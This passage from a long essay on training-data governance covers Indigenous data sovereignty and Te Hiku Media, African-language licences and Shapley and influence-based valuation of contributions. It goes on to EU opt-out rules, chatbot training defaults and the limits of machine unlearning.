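In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen (2025) argue that writers on shared data use the word "community" far too loosely. They borrow technology scholar Taylor Dotson's scale, which runs from thin communities to thick ones. In a thin community, people deal with each other briefly and for a particular purpose, as shoppers do, and settle disputes through neutral institutions such as courts. In a thick community, people have several kinds of ties to each other, help each other without expecting an immediate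 return, and share a moral outlook that is part of who they are.

People lose little by leaving a thin community but a great deal by leaving a thick one. Most people could stop using Reddit tomorrow, although Johnson's forum shows that people can lose something even there. A hospital that dislikes the rules of a data-sharing pool can withdraw. But someone who disagrees with her tribe's decision about its recordings can't stop being related to the people in them.

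Thickness also affects whether a group can govern anything. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that groups manage shared resources well when their membership is fairly stable and their members share beliefs, deal with each other directly and expect to keep doing so for a long time. Ostrom agreed that these conditions matter but didn't think they had to come first. A government can bring people together to manage a resource, and a community may grow out of the work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to create a new collective owner, but for some years that owner would be mainly a formal body with little community behind it.

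Fia and van Maanen call it "community-washing" when a policy credits a group with trust and solidarity that its members don't have. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a Google sister company's plan for a high-tech waterfront district, which included a scheme for governing the data collected there. They conclude that a city-wide data commons is bound to fail if it assumes that all the city's communities share the same interests. This case probably doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since the company blamed the pandemic's effect on the economy when it withdrew in 2020. But tenants, developers and commuters would have wanted different things from the same sensors.

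### The CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the movement for Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. It began well before chatbots, mostly in response to governments, which had long used statistics to manage Indigenous peoples, often in categories that made little sense to them. According to Fia and van Maanen, Indigenous groups want to stop harmful uses of data about them, but they also want governments to count them properly, because a people missing from the statistics is easy to ignore. Both demands follow from the desire for self-government, though they can look contradictory.

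In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published four principles known as CARE:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, for example through better services or new businesses, and not only supply it.
- **Authority to control:** they have the right to decide how others collect, interpret and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data must show how it supports the people it came from, including their languages and their ability to do such work themselves.
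- **Ethics:** the people's own view of harm and benefit should guide decisions throughout, including decisions about later uses that nobody planned.

CARE was partly a reply to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds the question of who benefits from the data and who may refuse its use. A dataset can satisfy both. For example, a catalogue can list a collection of recordings and explain how to apply for access, while a community body decides on each application.

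CARE treats a people as more than a collection of individuals. Consent from every speaker in a set of recordings would not satisfy it if the people as a whole had no say. The principles don't specify which body should decide or how it should treat members who disagree. Each people has to settle these questions itself, and some already had institutions for doing so.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to several iwi, or tribes. Its archive holds decades of interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. Te Hiku Media wanted software to transcribe the interviews so that learners could use them, but no company offered any that worked well. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud. Within ten days they had recorded more than 300 hours of labelled speech, enough for the broadcaster to train its own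 speech-recognition system.

Lionbridge, an American company that supplied data to the technology industry, offered to buy Māori speech by the hour. Te Hiku refused. Its leaders pointed out that New Zealand schools had once punished children for speaking Māori, and said they did not want foreign companies to sell the language back to those children's descendants as a service.

Te Hiku shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. As a guardian, Te Hiku looks after the recordings but does not own them. Anyone who uses them must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass benefits back to the Māori people. In terms of the bundle of rights, a guardian may exclude others and set conditions but may not sell the collection and keep the money. This avoids one problem with ordinary property, which is that the holder can sign it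 away.

Te Hiku has a much stronger case than Reddit for acting on others' behalf. Speakers knew what the recordings were for when they made them, and the iwi can replace the people in charge. The group's history also makes its claim more definite. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the language was a treasure that the state had a duty to protect. Bad transcription software could harm the language by filling the web with faulty Māori that learners would copy, and there are too few fluent speakers to correct it all. The claim that training data belongs to everyone has no comparable institution, shared grievance or specific harm behind it.

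That is a strong case for controlling the archive, but not the language. About 2,500 people took part in the competition, while nearly 900,000 New Zealanders identify as Māori, and five northern iwi can't speak for all of them. A speaker who disagrees with Te Hiku can record herself and sell the result to anyone. If enough people do that, a company won't need the archive. Companies may not need anyone's agreement either. A guardianship licence doesn't bind a company that found its recordings elsewhere, and in its paper on Whisper, a speech-recognition system released in 2022, OpenAI listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio in the training data, more than four times what the competition had collected.

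To close that gap, Māori institutions would need power over what individual speakers do with their own voices, as well as over foreign companies. That power would be a heavy burden on speakers who disagree with the institutions. Fia and van Maanen warn that policies built around a community's supposed character can harm vulnerable minorities within it, who may then find it harder even to explain what is wrong. The more close-knit the community, the more its members need a fair hearing within it, because they can't easily go elsewhere.

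### Licences for African languages

A standard open licence gives a village school and a multinational company the same permission. For languages with little recorded data, this often means local people collect the recordings and a foreign company with more computers builds the product. Several African groups have written licences to change that.

Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria led work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which takes its name from Igbo, a Nigerian language. The licence gives easier terms to users in developing countries and asks users elsewhere to return some benefit. The Esethu licence, introduced in 2025 with a collection of isiXhosa speech from South Africa, similarly favours African users. Payments from outsiders are meant to fund more data collection.

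These licences are easier to copy than Te Hiku's arrangement, since they don't require a tribal broadcaster. But their terms depend on who uses the data rather than who made it. The contributors to the isiXhosa collection speak one language, while the favoured users live all over a continent, so a Kenyan start-up may get better terms than a Xhosa speaker who runs a company in London. The people who drafted the licence and hold the dataset also make the decisions, unless they set up a way for speakers to do so. The rule still seems fairer than giving everyone the same permission. A speaker who dislikes it can decline to record anything, but she has less influence over what happens once she has contributed.

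### One country's claim on the world's writing

Sanders says the knowledge behind AI belongs to humanity, but his proposed fund would benefit Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity. If such a fund paid $1,000 a year to each of roughly 340 million Americans, the same money divided among everyone alive would come to about $40 each. If people are entitled to the money because humanity wrote the training data, it is hard to see why a Kenyan whose posts trained the model should get nothing while an American who has never written anything online gets the full amount.

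Americans probably contributed far more than 4 percent of the data, since so much of the web is in English. But people in Britain, India and Nigeria also write in English, as do many Germans when they answer questions about code. A larger contribution would justify giving Americans a larger share, but it wouldn't justify giving them all of it.

A better answer is that the American government can tax the leading AI companies because they are based in the United States, whatever they trained on. Governments routinely tax local companies without asking where their ideas came from. This defends the fund fairly well, but it no longer relies on the claim about data. It would also let China tax its own AI companies to benefit Chinese citizens, even if Americans had written much of their training data.

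Alternatively, each country could charge AI companies based on what they earn there. A rich country with many subscribers would then collect a lot, while a poor country with few subscribers would collect very little, even if its people had written millions of useful posts. A national fund could also hold part of its money in trust for foreigners. But if the money were divided equally among everyone in the world, an American fund would have to send about 96 percent of it abroad, which American voters are unlikely to approve.

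The claims based on power and lost jobs fit national borders better. American voters can reasonably demand a say over companies that affect their work and their elections, even if foreigners wrote most of the training data. But the same reasoning supports the claim of a translator in Lisbon who has lost her customers to an American model, and she can't vote in American elections.

Governments have tried before to treat a resource as the property of humanity. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. An international authority issues permits for them and is supposed to share the benefits fairly. The United States never joined, and in 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law instead. A powerful country may therefore profit from a resource while rejecting humanity's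 claim to it. The authority also deals with governments, so a similar body for training data would leave New Zealand's diplomats to speak for the Māori, an arrangement that Indigenous data sovereignty is largely meant to change.

Another of Ostrom's principles, as Garrido-Merchán explains it, is that large shared systems tend to last when smaller groups run their own affairs within bigger ones. A language community could decide about its archive, a country could tax the companies, and governments could negotiate the rest. These groups would still disagree about where each one's authority ends, but nobody would have to find a single owner for everything people have ever written.

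### Exclusive clubs

Smaller groups can represent their members better, but they can ignore everyone else. Prainsack warns in *Solidarity-based data governance* that data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and manage it together, can encourage "exclusive or even elitist" solidarity within the group. Suppose patients with a lung disease form a cooperative and license their scans to an insurer. The members share the fee, while people who never joined may face higher premiums. The people most likely to join such a cooperative have time for meetings and some idea of what their data is worth, and those who can't join may be poorer and sicker.

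Prainsack proposes three remedies that don't depend on membership. Public hospitals, universities and similar bodies should find it easier to use data in the public interest, since companies often face fewer obstacles now. Harm mitigation bodies should help people who were plausibly harmed by data use but have no legal remedy. Some of the profit from commercial uses should return to the public. An outsider whose premium rose because of the cooperative's scans could apply to a harm mitigation body, although she would first have to find out why it rose.

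A defender of cooperatives can reply that no existing group represents everyone, and that the usual alternative is a company deciding alone. Patients with an imperfect committee can at least ask what it agreed to and elect a different one, which Reddit's users can't do. Similarly, Te Hiku doesn't represent all Māori, but it answers to many more of them than Lionbridge would have.

This reply is persuasive as long as members can correct a bad decision. They can refuse to renew a two-year licence, but they can't undo the training a company did while the licence was in force. If a committee that speaks for a tenth of the patients allows a company to train on everybody's scans, the rest may be worse off than if nobody had claimed to represent them, because the company can now claim that they consented.

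## How much one person's data is worth

A patients' committee that licenses lung scans has to name a price and then divide the money among its members. Both jobs require some idea of what a scan is worth. There are three common ways to measure this, and they often disagree about the same data:

- **Marginal value:** how much worse the model would be if a company removed one contribution and kept everything else.
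- **Shapley value:** a contributor's share of the joint value, averaged over every order in which contributors could have joined.
- **Replacement cost:** what it would cost to produce an equally useful contribution from scratch.

### Two plumbers and a roofer

Suppose A and B are plumbers whose guides to boilers contain the same advice, and C is a roofer with a guide to roofs. A company trains a model on the guides and sells access to it. The company earns $60 if it uses only A's guide, only B's or both, $30 if it uses only C's, and $90 if it uses all three.

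If A withdraws his guide, the company still has B's and still earns $90, so A's marginal value is zero. B's is zero for the same reason, while C's is $30. But if A and B both withdraw, the company loses $60.

Each person's Shapley value is the average amount he or she adds when the three join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. A arrives before B in three of the orders and adds $60. In the other three he arrives after B and adds nothing, so his share is $30. B gets the same, and C adds $30 whenever she arrives. These shares add up to the whole $90, whereas the marginal values add up to only a third of it.

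Replacement cost depends on how much work the guides took, which need not match what they earn. Suppose each plumber spent 20 hours on his guide, C spent two hours on hers, and the going wage is $5 an hour. The three measures then give:

| Contributor | Marginal value | Shapley value | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $30 | $100 |
| B | $0 | $30 | $100 |
| C | $30 | $30 | $10 |

The marginal values make individual bargaining weak. The company can tell A that it doesn't need his guide, then tell B the same thing. A and B each have a reason to undercut the other, so the price falls towards zero, much as it did for the two similar users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. If they agree to sell only together, the company stands to lose $60, so they can ask for nearly that much even though the guides haven't changed.

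Data strikes rely on this effect, but they work only if almost everyone with similar data takes part. If a third plumber keeps selling the same guide, the company loses nothing when A and B both withhold theirs.

C can bargain alone because nobody else's guide covers roofs, but she is unlikely to get $30. The company could hire another roofer to write a similar guide for $10, so it has little reason to pay her more than that.

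Meta has already used marginal value as a legal argument. Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist who studies payment for data, quotes an expert witness for the company in a lawsuit brought by authors. The expert said a single book changed a model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06 percent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". But according to the Authors Guild, the court observed that books are especially valuable training data, and a Meta employee had called them the best resource the company could think of. One book can add almost nothing even if books as a whole are valuable, just as A's guide is worth nothing at the margin while the boiler guides together are worth $60.

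The expert's figure is also awkward for Meta, because if leaving out a book makes no difference to the model, Meta could respect its author's refusal and lose almost nothing.

### Dividing the joint value

Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, explains the point of the Shapley value with a jigsaw puzzle. Suppose that only the finished puzzle is worth anything and whoever places the last piece gets all the money. Everybody will then hide a piece. Averaging over all the orders solves this, because each piece comes last equally often and so gets an equal share. In general, contributor *i* gets

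φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* is everyone who joined before *i* and *v* is the value that a group's data produces.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four attractive properties of this rule: it distributes all the value, pays equivalent contributors equally, pays nothing to those who add nothing, and gives consistent totals across several tasks. But it is a rule for fair division and doesn't predict what anyone could get by bargaining. For example, A's Shapley value is $30 even if the company can get his guide for free.

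The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor, which the mathematics doesn't determine. The guides earn nothing without the company's engineers and computers, so the company could reasonably ask to be counted as a fourth member of the group. A would then add $60 only if he arrived after the company and before B, which happens in one-sixth of the possible orders. His share and B's would each fall from $30 to $10, C's would fall to $15, and the company would get $55.

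A contributor can also manipulate the result. Suppose A submits a second copy of his guide under a false name. There are now three identical guides, each worth $20, so A collects $40 and B's share drops to $20. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) addresses this kind of cheating, including the use of paraphrased and machine-made copies. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related "shell company attack", in which a firm splits its data among subsidiaries to increase its total payment, and proposes a version of the Shapley value that prevents it.

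*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving priority to the oldest source when several match. That would remove the incentive to make copies, but it would also favor A over B even if B wrote his guide independently a week later.

An evaluator has to choose what "value" means before calculating it. A hospital could judge a diagnostic model by its overall accuracy or by how many cancers it misses, and different patients' scans would matter most in each case. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) recalculated people's Shapley payouts under different performance measures. Most payouts were highly sensitive to the choice of measure, and a biased evaluator could pick one that favours a whole demographic group.

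Large numbers cause further trouble. An exact calculation has to consider every possible subset of contributors, and 30 contributors have more than a billion subsets. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders, and *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that a much simpler formula comes close when there are many data sources. With *I* sources, one source's Shapley value is roughly

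relative size × useful difference × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(*I* − 1)) / *I*

"Relative size" compares the dataset with the average one, and "useful difference" measures how far it differs from everyone else's in ways that affect performance. Going from a thousand sources to a million cuts the value of the same dataset by a factor of about 520. With a million sources, the Shapley value is still about 14 times the marginal value, because it includes orders in which the source joined early, when there was little other data. If a contributor's data is completely typical, the useful difference is zero and this part of her value disappears. The proof assumes that performance depends on the mix of data and not on the amount, so its result is a better guide to how shares shrink than to anyone's actual payment.

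### Estimating the effect of a removal

To measure a contribution's marginal value directly, a company would have to retrain its model without that contribution, then do the same for every other one. Influence functions avoid this by estimating the result of retraining. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017.

Take a plumber's post and a question about boilers that the trained model answers. The influence of the post on the answer is

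*g*(answer)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(post)

Here *g*(post) measures how the penalty on the post changes as each weight changes, and *g*(answer) does the same for the answer. *H* measures how sharply the penalty on the training data as a whole rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If training on the post and training on the answer would move the weights in the same direction, the post probably helped the model produce the answer.

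Suppose a model has one weight and a million training examples, *g*(post) is 2 and *H* is 4. Removing the post moves the weight by 2/4 = 0.5 millionths. If *g*(answer) is 3, the penalty on the answer rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 millionths. A real model has billions of weights, and *H* has an entry for every pair of them, so engineers have to approximate *H* as well.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change in the weights would make the model worse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption because companies rarely train them to that point. The usual mathematical fixes also change what the formula estimates. Even actual retraining gives an unreliable answer, because chance differences between two training runs can be larger than the effect of one post. A perfect estimate for A's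 guide would still be zero, and it wouldn't show that removing B's guide as well would cost $60.

### Four ways to pay

*Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated what would happen if companies paid people according to such estimates. It used ten datasets of 242 to about 420,000 training examples, on subjects such as income, credit, heart disease and product reviews. The models were small classifiers, which sort examples into categories, such as emails into spam and non-spam.

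The average correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.93 for the simplest kind of model, 0.63 for a somewhat more complex kind and only 0.24 for a neural network.

They then had to turn influence into money, which is difficult because some data makes a model worse and nobody wants to send contributors a bill. They tried four formulas. Suppose four people share $100 and their effects on a model are −10, 0, 1 and 2. Rounded to the nearest dollar, the payments are:

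| Formula | −10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: add the same amount to every effect so that the lowest becomes zero | $0 | $30 | $33 | $36 |
| Absolute value: ignore minus signs | $77 | $0 | $8 | $15 |
| Clipping: treat harmful data as worth zero | $0 | $0 | $33 | $67 |
| Binning: pay the better half twice as much as the rest | $17 | $17 | $33 | $33 |

Paying the most to the person whose data did the most harm makes some sense, though it seems perverse, because such data can alert developers to a problem they had missed. For example, a handwritten 7 with a bar through it may confuse a model that has to tell 7s from 1s.

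Vincent and colleagues compared the results using the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 100 if one person gets everything. Income in the United States scored 39.1. When each person had contributed one example, the shift formula produced scores near zero, while absolute value and clipping produced some scores around 80. In one simulation with an average payment of $1, a small group received $25 to $50 each.

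Some of the differences in payment were between demographic groups. With the absolute-value formula and the income dataset, the median payment to men was 2.5 times that to women, even though each person had contributed the same amount, one row of a table. The shift formula nearly eliminated the gaps between groups in the three datasets that recorded age, sex or race.

In the two datasets of reviews, even the shift formula gave very unequal payments, because a few people had written many of the reviews. Adding up each person's effects before applying the formula lowered the Gini index to at most 1.6.

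These models were much simpler than today's chatbots, so the exact figures won't carry over. But someone would still have to choose a payment formula for a chatbot, and that choice could matter more than anything the contributors did.

Payment formulas can also change what companies do. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside AI-generated alternatives. Without payment for training data, the platform has to preserve some sales for the weaker creator, or she will leave and take her data. If it shares AI revenue with her, it can raise the price of the creators' work until she sells nothing, and she will stay as a data supplier. Both creators then earn more, but customers are worse off. If the platform instead pays according to how much each creator's data improves the AI, her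 share may be too small to persuade her to stay.

With only two creators, the platform suffers when one leaves. If it had a million photographers, it would have much less reason to protect any one photographer's sales.

### Tracing the answers of large models

Researchers can now run influence estimates on very large models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied them to a model with 8 billion weights, scoring all 365 million passages in its training set against each query. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles models with up to 110 billion weights on four high-end processors.

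Accuracy is harder to demonstrate than speed. Liu and colleagues tested it on smaller models that they had trained further on 512 short passages. They repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and compared the actual effect of each omission with the estimate. On GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, their best method achieved a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 would mean it put the passages in exactly the right order. That is a good result, but nobody can repeat the check for every passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

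Sindlinger and colleagues used a different test, which is more relevant to payment. They trained one model on all the data and a second without the sentences that contained a particular fact or feature of language. If only the first model learned that fact or feature, they checked whether influence estimates picked out the removed sentences. They used GPT-2-style models and up to 5.6 billion tokens.

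The results varied greatly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the right feature. For words such as "himself", the best figure was 30 percent, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the estimates reached at most 35 percent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, when a fact involved two things, such as Paris and France, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of them and 19 percent mentioned both.

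Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". However, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified sources could lead to unfair compensation. A writer whose sentence stated the fact could reasonably complain if the money went to someone who had only mentioned Paris.

Their retraining results also suggest that facts are spread widely through a corpus. The Wikipedia model got 20.5 percent of the facts it had a fair chance to learn. After retraining without the sentences that supported those facts, it still got 17.3 percent. The filter may have missed some sentences, and models can sometimes guess. Still, the model got many facts right without any of their obvious sources, so it would be hard to say whom a company should pay for them.

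Other recent papers also give reasons for caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a paper on music, argues that the estimates are too unreliable for royalties. It notes that the same songs can rank at the top for quite different outputs, which suggests that the score sometimes depends more on the method than on the music. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes basing the form of a musician's contract on how accurately a platform can trace outputs to her catalogue.

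Companies have easier options than measuring influence. They can search for training texts that resemble an output, although Wührl and colleagues point out that resemblance doesn't show that the model relied on a particular text. They can publish a list of everything they used, which is enough for contributors who want credit or a flat fee. Or they can have the model look up articles while it answers and keep a log of them, though the log won't include what the model had already learned in training. ProRata runs such a service for Danish news publishers and offers its partners half of the revenue.

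### Rewriting the corpus

Estimating replacement cost requires no tracing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or 21 cents for a plumber's 100-word answer and $150 for a novel.

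These assumptions are deliberately low, since most novelists write more slowly than a typist types. This method would put the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

Kandpal and Raffel put the cost of the datasets at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models, but their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times, well above that range. The ratio is higher for models that were cheap to train, as DeepSeek-V3 was. If a company halves its computing bill, the ratio doubles, even though the people who wrote the data have done no more work.

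Kandpal and Raffel argue that paying the people behind the data should be the largest expense in building a model. Their estimate of what it would cost to have people rewrite the training data is strong evidence that the unpaid work was enormous, but it doesn't show what the data would sell for. For three of the ten companies they examined, the rewriting would have cost more than a year's revenue. A company facing that bill would buy less text. It could also reuse the text it bought, since Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Prices for particular works can also be far higher than the estimate. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title, about 33 times the estimated $150 for a novel.

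The estimate also isn't a debt that AI companies owe, because copying a text doesn't destroy it. Data is nonrival, so ten companies can train on the same web pages, and charging each of them the full cost of writing those pages would pay for the writing ten times over. Some of the writers also received a salary for their work or released it for anyone to use.

Kandpal and Raffel also acknowledge the objection that people who learn from published writing don't owe its authors a fee. Estimating replacement cost doesn't resolve that objection, but it shows how much money might be at stake.

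### Data made to order

Synthetic data weakens contributors' bargaining position. Suppose the company in the first example uses another model to write a boiler guide as good as the plumbers'. The new guide duplicates theirs, so the company would lose nothing even if A and B withdrew together. C is safer if that model can't write much about roofs.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data can partly replace human data, but not fully for unusual cases and new subjects. Wührl and colleagues add that facts, tastes and language keep changing, so companies will keep needing new data from people. For example, a plumber who has just repaired a new kind of boiler knows something that no older text contains.

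The model that wrote the synthetic guide may have learned from A and B. Wührl and colleagues argue that people should get credit and payment for synthetic data too, because companies could otherwise avoid giving either by having an intermediate model rewrite any text they want to use. This is convincing when the new text closely follows an old one. In other cases the extra step makes tracing even harder, since influence estimates for the second model would point to the synthetic guide and not to the plumbers.

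Experts who produce data on request have more bargaining power than people whose data already exists. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write training material for AI companies, has annual revenue of about $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The experts agree on an hourly rate before they start, when the company has no copy of their work and often no good substitute. Commissioning data also avoids a problem that arises when existing data is sold, because buyers can't judge that data without seeing it and can copy it once they have.

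Individuals can sell their data, at least if they have scarce knowledge and haven't already published it, but they are paid a wage. A plumber who spends an afternoon correcting a model's advice earns the same whether his corrections later bring in $10 or $10 million. His old forum posts still earn him nothing, and his corrections may make them even less valuable to the company.

### Paying one person and paying a group

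These numbers suggest that most contributors are unlikely to earn much individually from their data. The exceptions are people whose data is unusual, such as an artist with a much-imitated style or one of the few people recorded speaking a small language. Paying people according to their data's influence also fits poorly with the labour argument. A patient with a rare tumour might earn far more from her scan than a healthy patient would from his, although both did the same thing, which was to lie still for a few minutes.

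The case for individual control depends much less on how much one person's data is worth. One vote almost never decides an election, but that is no reason to take away a person's right to cast it. Similarly, a patient who wants her scan left out of a training set doesn't have to show that it would make a difference to the model.

The collective framing gets more support, because a group's data can be valuable even when no single member's data is. But whoever controls the pooled data can collect that value. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the people who created the data. The other 17 paid only intermediaries such as publishers and platforms.

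A group that did control its own data would still have to divide the money. Equal shares are easy to calculate, and hard to manipulate if nobody can join twice. But suppose there are a thousand plumbers with the same boiler guide and still only one roofer. An equal split of the $90 gives each of them about nine cents. The roofer could take $30 of value with her if she left, so she has little reason to stay. To keep her, the group would have to pay her more than the plumbers, so it would need to measure contributions at least roughly.

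## What individual ownership offers: consent, deletion, licences and lawsuits

A roofer who doesn't want to pool her guide with a thousand plumbers can act alone by refusing to let a company train on it, asking the company to delete it, selling a licence or suing. Some contributors have tried each option, so there is evidence about how well they work.

### Opting out on the web

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer) if they have lawful access to them. A right-holder can opt out by reserving her rights, and for works published online she should do so in a machine-readable form. She can't opt out of a separate exception for universities and other research organisations.

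Most people who opt out use a file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. It sits at the top level of a website and lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. A novelist can bar OpenAI's training crawler from her whole site in two lines. A crawler can still ignore the file, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to respect it when they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025.

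The file applies only to the site it is on, so it has no effect on a pirated copy of the novel elsewhere, or on copies that crawlers took before she wrote the file. A plumber who posts on a forum can't use one, because only the forum's owner can edit the forum's file. In 2025 Google used the same crawler for its search engine and for the AI answers above its search results, so a publisher that blocked the crawler to opt out of the answers would also have disappeared from search.

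An opt-out can also fail because of its wording. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in a dataset that LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled in 2021. The picture agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated downloading. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against him, partly because software in 2021 could not reliably interpret such terms. Language models can now interpret them easily, so the same terms might protect a picture that a company copies today.

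The EU adopted Article 4 more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and people dispute whether it covers the training of such models. The EU's highest court is now considering the question in a case brought against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges non-binding advice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he wants them to reject the questions about training because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He still addresses those questions in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), concluding that training involves copying and that exempting the copies under Article 4 would not unreasonably harm right-holders. If the judges eventually agree, the opt-out will be a European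 author's main protection against training.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out. Biga argues that if companies needed permission for every text, many people could each block a use that would benefit everyone, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Biga estimates that by 2035 the opt-out will have added €942 billion more to the EU's output than a rule requiring permission would, and that abolishing the right to opt out would add another €258 billion. These figures depend on the assumption that asking permission would slow AI down substantially, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

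An opt-out shifts the burden of asking from a few companies to millions of contributors, who have to find out which companies are collecting their work and tell each of them to stop. If forty companies each had a form that took five minutes, one person would need more than three hours to complete them all.

Most people seem to want companies to ask before training on copyrighted work. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found that 90 percent of the public and 64 percent of AI practitioners opposed training on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. The survey covered 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, mostly in Europe, and recruited them through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, which may have attracted people with strong views. The 31 percent of practitioners who favoured training without consent are only about 24 people. Still,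 the gap between the groups is wide. The paper suggests this is because practitioners know how tedious it is to trace right-holders, and some would earn more if they didn't have to.

### Objecting to the use of posts and chats

European data protection law gives people a different way to refuse. If a company relies on its "legitimate interest" to train on personal data, the people described in the data can object. At present they must give reasons relating to their situation, and the company can override the objection if its own reasons are compelling enough.

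Meta's European users were among the first to try this on a large scale. In 2024 Meta announced that it would train on their public posts unless they objected by 26 June. *Context, Consent, and Control* (Salvaggio, 2024) reports complaints that Meta had made the process confusing on purpose. It points out that a company gains from a bad opt-out form, because it gets the data of everybody who gives up. Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request and went ahead in May 2025 with a simpler form, after a German court refused to stop it.

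Meta told users that even after a successful objection, it might still train on information about them if someone else posted their picture or mentioned them in a caption.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and would let people object without giving a reason. People would still have to know that a company had their data before they could object.

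Chatbot users face similar defaults. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. Companies generally leave business customers' data out of training by default. Anthropic had been an exception among the consumer services until August 2025, when it asked users to choose, with the switch that allowed training already on. If users left it on, Anthropic could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

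A user who turns training off later keeps her new chats out of future models, but this doesn't remove her old chats from models already trained on them.

### What deletion removes

A company can delete the plumber's answer from its files in seconds, but this does not change the weights of a model it has already trained. Salvaggio describes a dataset that Stanford researchers made from the live stream of a San Francisco laundromat. Chinese military researchers used it in work on recognising people by how they walk. Stanford withdrew the dataset, but by then the technology existed.

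The only sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for one person. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. Suppose a company splits its data into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete one record, it retrains only the model that learned from it. But if 20 people ask for deletion at the same time, the company will have to retrain about 13 of the models on average, which loses most of the saving. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, so the method suits simple classifiers much better than chatbots.

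Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust a finished model, which they call machine unlearning. One common method continues the training but tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

penalty on the data to keep − λ × penalty on the data to forget

Here λ sets how strongly the model should forget. The penalty (−log *p*, as in ordinary training) grows without limit as the probability *p* approaches zero. The program can therefore keep reducing the total by making the unwanted text less likely, until the model becomes worse at everything else.

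Unlearning can also go too far. A model that was never trained on the plumber's answer might give the next word in that answer a probability of one in fifty. If the probability after unlearning is one in a million, anyone who checks can tell that the company removed something.

Other methods mostly hide the text. In a 2024 experiment, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models kept about 21 percent of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to run models on cheaper computers, the figure rose to 83 percent. Newer methods may do better, but a person who asks for deletion can't easily check whether the method worked.

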